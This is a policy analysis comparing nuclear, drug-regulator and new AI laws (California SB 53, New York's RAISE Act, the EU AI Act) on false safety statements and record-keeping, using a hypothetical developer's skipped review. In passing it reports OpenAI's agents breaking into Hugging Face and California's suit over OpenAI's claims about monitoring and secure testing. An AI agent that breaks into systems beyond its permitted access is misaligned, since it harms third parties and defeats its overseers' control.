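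The 1991 rule covered people who worked for licensees or supplied them, but not applicants for licences or companies that held or wanted other NRC approvals, such as certificates for the casks that store spent fuel. A cask maker could have obtained a certificate with falsified data, and the individuals responsible might have escaped liability because no licensee was in violation. In 1998 the NRC extended the rule to these groups and to their employees and contractors.

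The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that this was unnecessary because a federal criminal statute already punishes false statements to government agencies. The NRC replied that the statute did not cover other misconduct. It also argued that it was more likely to use civil penalties in suitable cases because they were less drastic than prosecution. The agency has since repeated the rule almost word for word in its newer Part 53, in a section also titled *Deliberate misconduct*. That version extends to companies seeking approval for a standard reactor design.

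### From a suspicion to a sanction

The NRC's criminal investigators, who have worked in its Office of Investigations since 1982, do most of the work of proving deliberate misconduct. They take cases at the request of NRC officials or on their own initiative. Suspicions may come from worker complaints or inspections. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a case in which inspectors noticed inconsistencies in a licensee's records of its annual coordination with local police. Investigators concluded that the licensee's radiation safety officer had deliberately failed to coordinate with the police and to keep the required records. NRC staff were still deciding how to respond when the report came out in February 2026.

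In another case in the same report, trainee reactor operators allegedly signed for control-room watches they had not completed. The investigators did not substantiate deliberate falsification, but they found that misunderstanding of the training rules was widespread. A false signature is fairly easy to establish from records, but the investigators also needed evidence of what the trainees believed the rules to be.

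If investigators substantiate an allegation, NRC staff assign the violation a severity level from IV (least serious) to I (most serious). Levels I to III are "escalated", which means a formal notice of violation and possibly a civil penalty. Wilfulness, which here includes careless disregard as well as deliberate intent, can raise the level. A company can therefore receive a heavier sanction for careless disregard that would not make an unlicensed employee liable under 50.5. Licensed reactor operators are more exposed than other workers because the NRC can act against them without proving deliberate misconduct.

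In a case from fiscal 2025, a senior reactor operator had deliberately put inaccurate documentation into the plant's corrective action programme, the system for recording and fixing problems. Another licensed operator had bypassed steps in a procedure with careless disregard. The NRC identified six apparent violations, three involving wrongdoing. Mediation with the company ended in a confirmatory order, and the NRC issued notices of violation to two former operators.

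The NRC can also bar a person from licensed work for a fixed period or permanently. The ban can begin before any hearing if the NRC finds that the conduct was wilful or that public health and safety require it to begin immediately. The person can challenge the early start and ordinarily gets a decision within about 15 days. To keep the ban in force, the staff need only "adequate evidence", which is less than they need to win the case itself. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) made clear that the staff have to persuade the hearing officer, after a judge pointed out that the old wording could suggest this burden was on the person challenging the ban.

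In the most serious cases, the NRC refers people to the Justice Department. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-37* (1992) describes an early example. Inspectors had repeatedly failed to find three industrial scales containing radioactive material. An investigation concluded that someone had buried them and that several people might have conspired to deceive the NRC about it. The company's president pleaded guilty to conspiring to dispose of the scales improperly and received three years' probation and a $30,000 fine. The NRC's Enforcement Manual now has guidance on how to handle people who report misconduct they took part in.

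### Penalties in practice

The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains that the usual inflation increase was not made in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation. A separate law on fraud against government programmes allows a penalty of up to $14,308 for each false claim or statement. The NRC can also revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application.

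Actual penalties are much smaller. In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by a law firm that advises nuclear companies. Twelve came with proposed civil penalties, totalling $203,400, and only two of those twelve involved wilfulness. That total was less than the maximum for a single violation lasting one day. None of the penalties was against a reactor operator. In 2024 the agency proposed $188,000 in penalties across 14 notices, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*.

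The NRC considers it a good sign that most notices carry no penalty, because it believes this shows that licensees are finding and correcting their own violations. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the agency had become more lenient. They also leave out much of what an individual stands to lose. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* lists a Severity Level III notice issued to one person under section 50.5 in July 2025. A published finding of deliberate misconduct could harm a career in the industry more than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

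Investigations into false statements are also few. The Office of Investigations handled 137 cases in fiscal 2025. It opened 90 of them that year, including 11 about suspected material false statements. It closed 62 full investigations, each in a year or less. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) points out that the office did not publish how many of these substantiated wrongdoing, although it had done so in earlier years. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how often a suspicion of lying proves correct.

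The agency is now reorganising this work. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to process licence applications faster. In November the Commission approved more flexible base penalties for some violations (Morgan Lewis, *SECY-24-0009 Explained*, 2025). Its revised enforcement policy took effect in February 2026 and includes new guidance on actions involving individuals (NRC, 2026).

The changes to staffing and inspection may matter more. The Office of Enforcement is no longer a separate office, and the work of the Office of Investigations has moved to a new Division of Investigations. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) interprets the enforcement change as a shift of focus and resources to licensing. The NRC has acknowledged that it loses some efficiency without a central enforcement office, but says strong oversight will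 keep decisions consistent. It has eliminated five procedures for the inspectors stationed at reactors and moved the parts most relevant to risk into other procedures. Since 2025, its guidance has been for inspectors to check the minimum number of samples instead of a number nearer the middle of the range, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

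A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The reforms have not changed the wording of the two rules, but they could weaken enforcement, because an inspector who checks fewer samples has fewer chances to notice a false record, such as the inconsistent entries about local police.

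### Davis-Besse and the proof of knowledge

In 2001, FirstEnergy operated Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. That August, the NRC asked plant operators about possible cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor head, the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Plants at high risk had to inspect by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait, and it gave the NRC a misleadingly favourable account of its earlier inspections, in which deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the head. The agency let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressurised water.

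The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, and conceded that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations.

The cases against individuals were harder. On January 4, 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse employee, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately. The order charged him with contributing to submissions he knew were materially incomplete or inaccurate. A grand jury then indicted him for making false statements to the NRC. In 2007, a jury convicted him and acquitted a consultant tried with him. Another jury convicted a plant engineer in 2008. A federal appeals court upheld Geisen's conviction in 2010.

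Geisen also contested his ban before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's own tribunal, and won. His win is surprising given the jury's verdict, because prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while the NRC staff only had to show that theirs was more likely true than not.

The judge told the jurors they could convict Geisen if he knew the statements were false, or if he had acted with "deliberate ignorance" of their falsity by avoiding facts that would have shown him the truth. They found him guilty without specifying which. Someone convicted of a crime ordinarily cannot later dispute the facts on which the conviction depended. But Section 50.5 requires actual knowledge, and the NRC staff conceded that deliberate ignorance was not enough. Because the jury might have convicted Geisen for deliberate ignorance, a majority of the Board refused to treat the verdict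 as proof of knowledge. The staff therefore had to prove knowledge separately, and failed. The Commission upheld the Board in 2010 and called the difference between the two standards "decisive".

The Board's decision doesn't show that the jury was wrong. The jurors may have found only deliberate ignorance, or the Board may have weighed the same evidence differently. The decision also helped Geisen little in practice. He had never challenged the immediate effect of the order, so by the time the Board ruled in August 2009 he had been out of the industry for more than three and a half of the five years.

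The NRC then tried to close the gap with a 2014 proposal that would have covered a person who believed there was a high probability that information was false and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The proposal followed a 2011 Supreme Court decision that distinguished deliberate ignorance from recklessness. Nearly all the federal appeals courts already treated deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge in criminal cases. The exception was the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which doubted that a person can act "knowingly" without knowing what is going on.

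In 2015 the NRC dropped the proposal. It agreed with commenters that the standard was too subjective to apply easily and would complicate enforcement without enough benefit to justify it. The criticism has some force, because an investigator would have to show both what a person suspected and why they didn't look. But proving actual knowledge also means proving what was in someone's mind. The NRC's decision also leaves a person who carefully avoids the truth better off before the agency than in most criminal courts.

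The table below shows how much the consequences of a false statement depend on the state of mind behind it. It assumes that the statement is material and concerns an unlicensed employee.

| State of mind | Company, under section 50.9 | Individual, under section 50.5 | Individual, in a criminal false-statement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Violation | Not liable | Not guilty |
| Careless disregard | Violation, possibly at a higher severity level | Not liable | Generally not enough |
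| Deliberate ignorance | Violation, possibly at a higher severity level | Not liable | Enough in most federal courts |
| Actual knowledge | Violation, possibly at a higher severity level | Liable | Enough |

### What the rule would reach at an AI developer

Suppose a legislature copied the two sections, replacing "licensee" with "AI developer" and the NRC with an AI regulator. The company's duty would cover what it told the regulator and the records the law required it to keep. If those records included the minutes of its review body, false minutes would be a violation even if no one outside the company saw them. The duty would not cover public statements, though it would cover the same sentences in a required filing. It would therefore exclude OpenAI's assurance to a reporter about the review of GPT-5.3-Codex and most of the public claims about monitoring over which California is suing OpenAI.

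The duty would be most useful where nobody appears to have lied, as with Anthropic's February 2026 report, which left out the gap in the company's biological filters. If Anthropic had filed that report with a regulator, and the gap was material, the company would have been in violation whether or not anyone there knew about the gap. The exception for later discoveries would not have helped, because the report was already incomplete when the company made it. Individuals would have been liable only if they knew about the gap.

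Section 50.5 would fit the disputed conversations inside OpenAI better than laws that punish only lies told to the government. A chief executive who told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three features, knowing it had approved only one, would arguably have submitted false information to the company itself. The claim about the legal department would also qualify if Altman knew it was false, even though Mira Murati had checked it and, on her account, sent the model to the board anyway. In both cases the regulator would still have to prove what Altman knew, and he could raise the same defence that succeeded for Geisen before the NRC's tribunal.

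The unreviewed launch in India would be a harder case, because Altman's reported silence may not count as an incomplete submission. The prohibition on deliberate misconduct covers omissions and knowing breaches of company policy, but only if they result, or would have resulted, in a violation of a legal requirement. Skipping a voluntary review would not be enough. The legislature would first have to make the review compulsory or require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It would also have to decide whether the rule covers a partner such as Microsoft, which launched the model, since section 50.5 was written for suppliers and contractors. The rule would already cover outside testers hired by a developer, who would be liable if they knowingly gave the developer a false report.

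Unclear safety frameworks would protect individuals much as unclear training rules protected the trainee operators. If OpenAI's staff honestly believed their narrow reading of the safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was correct, they would not be liable even if a regulator later rejected it.

The penalties would need rethinking too. A fine of $372,240 a day is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and the NRC seldom proposes a fine near that size. A ban would worry an executive more, but it works in the nuclear industry because the NRC controls who may do licensed work. An AI regulator would need its own list of jobs or activities from which it could ban people.

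Lawmakers would also have to decide what to do about executives who avoid asking whether a review took place. They could adopt the deliberate-ignorance wording that the NRC abandoned in 2015, or require anyone who tells the regulator that a model has passed its review to read the review body's decision first. Under the second option, an investigator could prove a breach by showing that the executive had never opened the document, without proving what the executive suspected was in it.

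## What AI laws say about false safety statements

California, New York and the European Union now let public authorities seek fines from AI developers for some false statements about safety, though no AI law copies the nuclear rule. Their laws penalise the developer and have no equivalent of Section 50.5, which lets the NRC act against the employee who lied. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

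### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have more duties.

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented, or are complying with, their own safety frameworks.

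The first prohibition covers only catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The second prohibition fits claims about review status better, because if Corvane's framework requires a review before release, "C5 has passed its safety review" is a statement about compliance, whatever risk the review concerned.

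SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping a promised review can be a violation even if nobody makes a false statement about it. However, developers write their own frameworks and can change them. They have 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so for up to a month outsiders may be comparing a developer's conduct with rules the developer has already replaced.

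SB 53's ban on false statements exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and were "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions are required, and a spokesperson who honestly repeats a rumour that a model passed its review meets the first but probably not the second. SB 53 is therefore stricter than Section 50.5, which requires actual knowledge, and more lenient than Section 50.9, under which a nuclear company is in violation even if its mistake was reasonable. SB 53 does not specify whose belief counts when a salesperson sincerely describes C5 as approved but an engineer knows that the required filter is off.

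The exception covers only statements. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception would excuse its public assurance of compliance, but not the breach of the framework.

The wording is not limited to public statements, so it could cover statements made in a sales call to a hospital. It is less clear whether a chief executive who misleads the directors has made a statement on behalf of the company, since the directors are part of the company too. The nuclear rule avoids this problem because it expressly covers false information given to the licensee.

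### What developers must report and keep

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include these in the system card. A developer that never did a required assessment must either leave out the summary, which readers can notice, or publish a false one.

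Outsiders have a harder time tracking models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential. The ban would cover a false summary, but the office receives nothing else to check it against.

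The section's only record-keeping rule concerns redactions. A developer that redacts part of a required publication must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. The section does not require it to keep the raw test results, the minutes of its review body or the identifier of the model it tested. Section 50.9, by contrast, covers every record that the law requires a nuclear company to keep.

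The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only for large developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is also prohibited from lying about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for it if it does.

### What legislators removed

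An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was tougher. It would have made developers certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury. Perjury is a crime committed by a person, so this would have put the individual who signed at risk, much as Section 50.5 does. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, before they passed the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed.

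The version that reached Newsom still required outside audits and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of developers' records. If a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, but he also called for consequences that were "clear and enforceable".

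SB 53 began as a narrower bill and lost further provisions in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, including several that affect false claims about reviews:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The exception for reasonable statements in good faith was new.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
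- Assessments of internal models became confidential summaries instead of public documents.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Business groups still thought the bill was too harsh. They told the committee that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. That request is reasonable for a late form, but it would also let a company that lied deliberately benefit from the lie until someone noticed, then avoid the penalty by correcting it.

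According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked for a stronger one in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

California's November 2026 suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its monitoring and secure testing. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites only the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, although SB 53 would seem the natural basis for the suit. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later passage that gives the action's purpose as enforcing "California's consumer protection laws" and ending the nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) names the same two legal bases. It reports a request for $2,500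 per violation from each defendant and mentions no request for SB 53's $1 million.

SB 53 therefore does not appear to be a separate claim in the suit, but it could still support the state's case. The unfair-competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and plaintiffs can ordinarily use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, which would matter under SB 53 if those policies were part of its safety framework.

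The older laws give the state more remedies than SB 53, whose penalty section provides only for fines. The unfair-competition law allows injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, according to the California Attorney General's summary of penalties. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works, and he is also asking for restitution and the surrender of profits.

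The unfair-competition law also covers a wider range of statements. For example, it can cover a misleading assurance to customers that test environments are secure, even if the assurance doesn't concern a catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The state has to show that the practice was likely to deceive the public, but doesn't have to prove intent. The state can also challenge assurances that OpenAI gave before SB 53 took effect.

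The nuisance claim does not depend on a false statement. According to Boone, Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. A court could accept this and order stronger safeguards without deciding whether OpenAI had described the old ones accurately. OpenAI disputes the state's account.

The Midas Project has made at least two public accusations against OpenAI under SB 53. Besides the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the group said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Because that accusation concerns a missing document, an exception for good faith would not arise, which would make it simpler to prove than a false statement.

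### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's two prohibitions and its good-faith exception almost word for word.

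An earlier version seems to have banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The final ban is stronger in that it covers statements outside those documents and does not require proof of knowledge, but the fines are lower. The amendment cut the maximum by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, because the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

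New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating an office to supervise developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must give this office quarterly summaries of internal risk unless it agrees to another schedule, whereas in California they choose the schedule themselves. The office must consider passing the summaries to the attorney general. It can also make rules, which might require more detailed evidence.

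Large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with the office every two years. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office can impose a penalty, after notice and a hearing, of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to correct false information in its statement. This penalty has little to do with safety reviews, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

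### The EU AI Act

The European Union gives its regulator far more power to obtain records. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for these models.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documentation that the act obliges it to prepare, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including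 source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that makes an honest mistake should escape one, as it should in California.

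The provision on misleading information applies to answers to formal requests. It does not cover a false statement in a press interview, although SB 53 might. The Commission could still ask the developer whether the statement was true and demand the supporting file. A false answer would then expose the company to the larger fine.

### Consumer-protection and securities law

Other laws apply to false safety claims because of who relies on those claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers without proving intent, and it can demand documents. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order.

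States can also sue executives under consumer laws. Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is against two OpenAI entities and unnamed defendants, and does not name Altman.

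Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in a private company. The main federal fraud rule requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness. For some other charges, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needs to show only negligence. The false statement must also matter to investors. A skipped review of a minor feature might not matter to them, but a false assurance about a flagship model just before a share sale probably would.

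The SEC's 2022 case against Boeing is a close parallel to an AI developer making a false claim about a safety review. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing issued a press release that said the aircraft was safe but did not disclose that an internal safety review had found an ongoing safety issue in its flight-control software. The SEC charged the company and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with negligently misleading investors. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

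The table compares these laws with the nuclear rule.

| Law | Who is liable | State of mind | Who can demand records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | Companies and individuals | Irrelevant for companies; actual knowledge for individuals | NRC | $372,240 per violation per day; industry bans for individuals |
| SB 53 | Large developers | Exempts reasonable statements in good faith | Attorney General, through general subpoena powers | $1 million per violation |
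| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Exempts reasonable statements in good faith | Attorney general, through general subpoena powers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California unfair-competition law | Companies and individuals | No intent needed for deceptive practices | Attorney General, by subpoena | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
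| Federal securities law | Companies and individuals | Intent or recklessness; negligence for some SEC claims | SEC, by subpoena | Fines, surrender of profits, bans from running public companies |

A subpoena is weaker than routine inspection because investigators need a reason to look before they send one, and the company can contest it or answer slowly. For example, California says OpenAI gave it thin answers.

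### When a false claim pays

A simple formula gives a rough idea of whether these penalties are large enough. Let *G* be what a company gains from a false claim, *p* the chance that it is caught and punished, and *F* the penalty. The claim does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a false claim has a 50% chance of being punished, the expected penalty under SB 53's $1 million maximum is $500,000. A company that cares only about money would make any false claim worth more than that. Under the original $10 million cap, the threshold would have been $5 million.

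Suppose Corvane can launch C5 two weeks early by pretending that its review is complete, and earns an extra $2 million in profit on each of those 14 days, or $28 million in total. Even if punishment were certain, a single $1 million fine would leave it $27 million ahead. If the chance of punishment were 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $56 million to deter it. To reach that amount, California would need to prove more than 56 violations of SB 53 at the maximum fine, or more than 22,400 violations of the unfair-competition law.

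The second number is more realistic than it looks, because courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

A European fine could also outweigh the $28 million gain. If Corvane's turnover were the equivalent of $3 billion, the maximum fine would be $90 million, and a 50% chance of paying it would mean an expected loss of $45 million. At the same 50% chance, a nuclear fine would have to exceed $56 million, which would require a violation lasting 151 days at the full daily rate.

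These calculations assume maximum penalties and a high chance of punishment, so they probably overstate how well the laws deter false claims. A developer is punished only if someone notices the false claim and the authorities bring a case and win it. If the chances of these three steps were 40%, 50% and 50%, the chance of punishment would be 10%, and SB 53 would deter only gains below $100,000. Nobody has measured the real probabilities for AI developers. The disputed statements about GPT-4 took more than two years to reach the public, which suggests that a false claim can go unnoticed for a long time.

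### What the formula leaves out

A court can also take away the gain. If Corvane had to surrender its profit as well as pay the fine, it would lose *G* + *F* when caught, and the false claim would be unprofitable on average if *p* × (*G* + *F*) > *G*. At a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would then deter gains of up to $1 million, twice as much as before. Without a fine, surrendering the profit would not be enough to deter false claims, because a company that is caught only some of the time keeps its gains the rest of the time.

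Injunctions can cost more than fines. An order to suspend a model for a month would cost Corvane $60 million at its assumed rate of profit, more than twice what it gained by launching early. A court can also require better monitoring or outside checks, which makes later false claims riskier.

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure in money. Lansing compares OpenAI with the driverless-car company Waymo, which pulled its cars off highways across its markets after California barred them from the state's freeways. Andrew Hawkins, an editor at The Verge, attributed this to Waymo's need for a reputation for safety as it plans to expand to London and Japan. An AI developer that needs regulators' goodwill or sells to cautious customers such as hospitals may have a similar reason to protect its reputation. But a falsehood damages a company's reputation only if people learn of it, so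 this penalty depends on detection as much as a fine does.

Personal liability can deter an executive when a fine on the company might not. Suppose Corvane's head of product will receive a $200,000 bonus if C5 launches on time. A fine on the company comes out of its shareholders' money, and she may have left by the time it pays. A five-year ban from a job that pays $500,000 a year could cost her up to $2.5 million. Even a 10% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $250,000, which is more than the bonus. Personal liability is the main deterrent that AI laws lost when California legislators dropped certification under penalty of perjury, and it is why a rule like Section 50.5 could matter even with modest fines.

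Heavier penalties may also lead companies to disclose less, for fear of being wrong. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring some disclosures and excusing reasonable mistakes. Better detection would also strengthen deterrence. If it raised the overall chance of punishment from 10% to 50%, SB 53's break-even point would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, as it would if the fine were five times larger. To achieve that, investigators would need records showing whether a review took place, and SB 53 does little to make developers keep them.

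## How drug regulators police the integrity of records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies keep the kind of records that SB 53 does not require of AI developers. A company must save the raw data behind each test result and a history of any changes to that data, and FDA inspectors examine the computers and notebooks as well as the results. A laboratory can break these rules even if every result it reported was correct.

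Drug manufacturers, like AI developers, test their own products, and an internal group called the quality unit decides whether each batch can go on sale. The quality unit works largely from results that laboratory staff compile, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from a Capabilities Report. If someone leaves out a bad result, the reviewers may approve the product in good faith.

### ALCOA and the rules behind it

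The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency interprets its record rules. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the minimum standard for making drugs.) It wants data to have five properties, which the industry remembers as ALCOA:

- **Attributable:** the record identifies the person who did the work or changed the data.
- **Legible:** other people can read it.
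- **Contemporaneous:** staff record each step as they carry it out.
- **Original:** the company keeps the first record or a true copy. An analyst may not write a reading on scrap paper, copy it into the official notebook and throw the scrap away.
- **Accurate:** the record matches what happened.

For electronic data, regulators rely heavily on the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log that the computer generates itself. It should show who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. A printout is often no substitute for the electronic file, because an analyst can reprocess the files from some instruments to make a measurement look larger or smaller, then print only the preferred version.

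The guidance is not binding, but it rests on regulations that are. Four sections of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations matter most here:

- Section 211.68 covers computer systems. Only authorised staff may change production and laboratory records. The company must check computer output for accuracy and keep exact, complete backups that are safe from alteration, erasure and loss.
- Section 211.180 requires companies to retain original records or accurate copies, and to let inspectors read and copy them.
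- Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review production and control records, which the FDA takes to include their audit trails. The company must also investigate unexplained discrepancies and failed batches, even if it has already shipped the batch.
- Section 211.194 requires laboratory records to contain complete data from all tests, and a second person to review them.

"Complete" records include failing results. A company can set aside a failing result only if it documents a sound scientific reason, and even then the original result stays in the file sent to the quality unit. Under such a rule, Corvane's review body would have seen the two biology tests that C5 failed, although a manager could still have left them out of the summary for the regulator.

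### Why a weak system is a violation in itself

Under federal law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the methods or controls used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice. Control of records is part of that practice, so the FDA can cite a company for the way its computers are set up, even if it finds nothing wrong with the drug itself.

The FDA treats shared logins as a violation, except for viewing data, because they make actions impossible to attribute. If six analysts use one password, the audit trail may show that a result was deleted at four o'clock but not who deleted it. At Genzyme, part of the drug company Sanofi, changes to records were not always traceable to a specific person, according to RAPS's *FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records*. Genzyme told the FDA that it had begun corrective action, but the agency did not consider the plan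 comprehensive enough.

If analysts can freely delete failing results, a file with no failures is weak evidence that every test passed. The FDA recommends that the people with administrator rights over a system be independent of those responsible for its contents.

The FDA also expects whoever reviews a record to review its audit trail, the history of changes made to it. If the rules call for a review of the data before the batch goes on sale, the FDA expects the reviewer to check the audit trail by then too. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2016) reported on a company that had never reviewed the audit trails of its main laboratory system before the FDA inspected it.

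Under these rules, an FDA inspector only has to show that an analyst could delete results. By contrast, the nuclear regulator's staff lost their case against David Geisen, the former Davis-Besse employee, because they had to prove what he knew and could not. The drawback is that such a citation is weak evidence of dishonesty, since a laboratory with scrupulous staff also breaks the rule if they share a password.

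### What inspectors find in the data

An inspector can check a reported result by tracing it back to the instrument's original file, then reviewing the audit trail and the list of people who had permission to change the file. The FDA did much of this in October 2015 at Interpharm Praha, a Czech manufacturer.

Interpharm tested its drugs by chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and plots each one as a peak. Software calculates how much of each ingredient is present from the area under its peak. Analysts can also set the edges of a peak by hand, which is called manual integration. This can be legitimate, but it can also make the amount of an impurity look smaller than it is.

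Inspectors reviewed an audit trail of 8,906 entries. According to the FDA's subsequent warning letter, *Interpharm Praha A.S. 10/18/16* (2016), these included at least 1,441 deleted results, 3,643 manual integrations and 194 altered sets of samples. If none of these overlap, they make up 5,278 entries, or 59% of the total. Staff confirmed that such actions were common.

Inspectors also found peaks that nobody had measured. These could have been impurities, but the packages sent to the quality unit omitted them, so the unit was approving batches on incomplete data. The letter does not establish how many of the changes were improper or whether any drug was unsafe. Because the company had allowed changes without justification, it would have had difficulty showing that the changes were harmless.

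At Fareva Amboise, a French factory that makes human and animal medicines, the instruments held results that were missing from the paperwork. The company used particle counters to check the air where it filled sterile products. In September 2025, inspectors found several readings above the permitted limit in the counters' memory. According to the FDA's *Fareva Amboise* (2026), the company could not produce the original printouts. Staff had repeated the tests and kept only the passing results. Operators could also freely change the date and alarm limits on the counters. Nobody could check older readings, because a vendor had erased the memory during a calibration and Fareva had no backup.

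Sometimes the official records contradict one another. Global Calcium, an Indian maker of drug ingredients, gave inspectors production records that showed the same equipment making two different ingredients at the same time. On the first morning of that inspection, in July 2024, inspectors also noticed spreadsheets on a computer in a production office. By the time they came back the next day to read them, someone had deleted them all.

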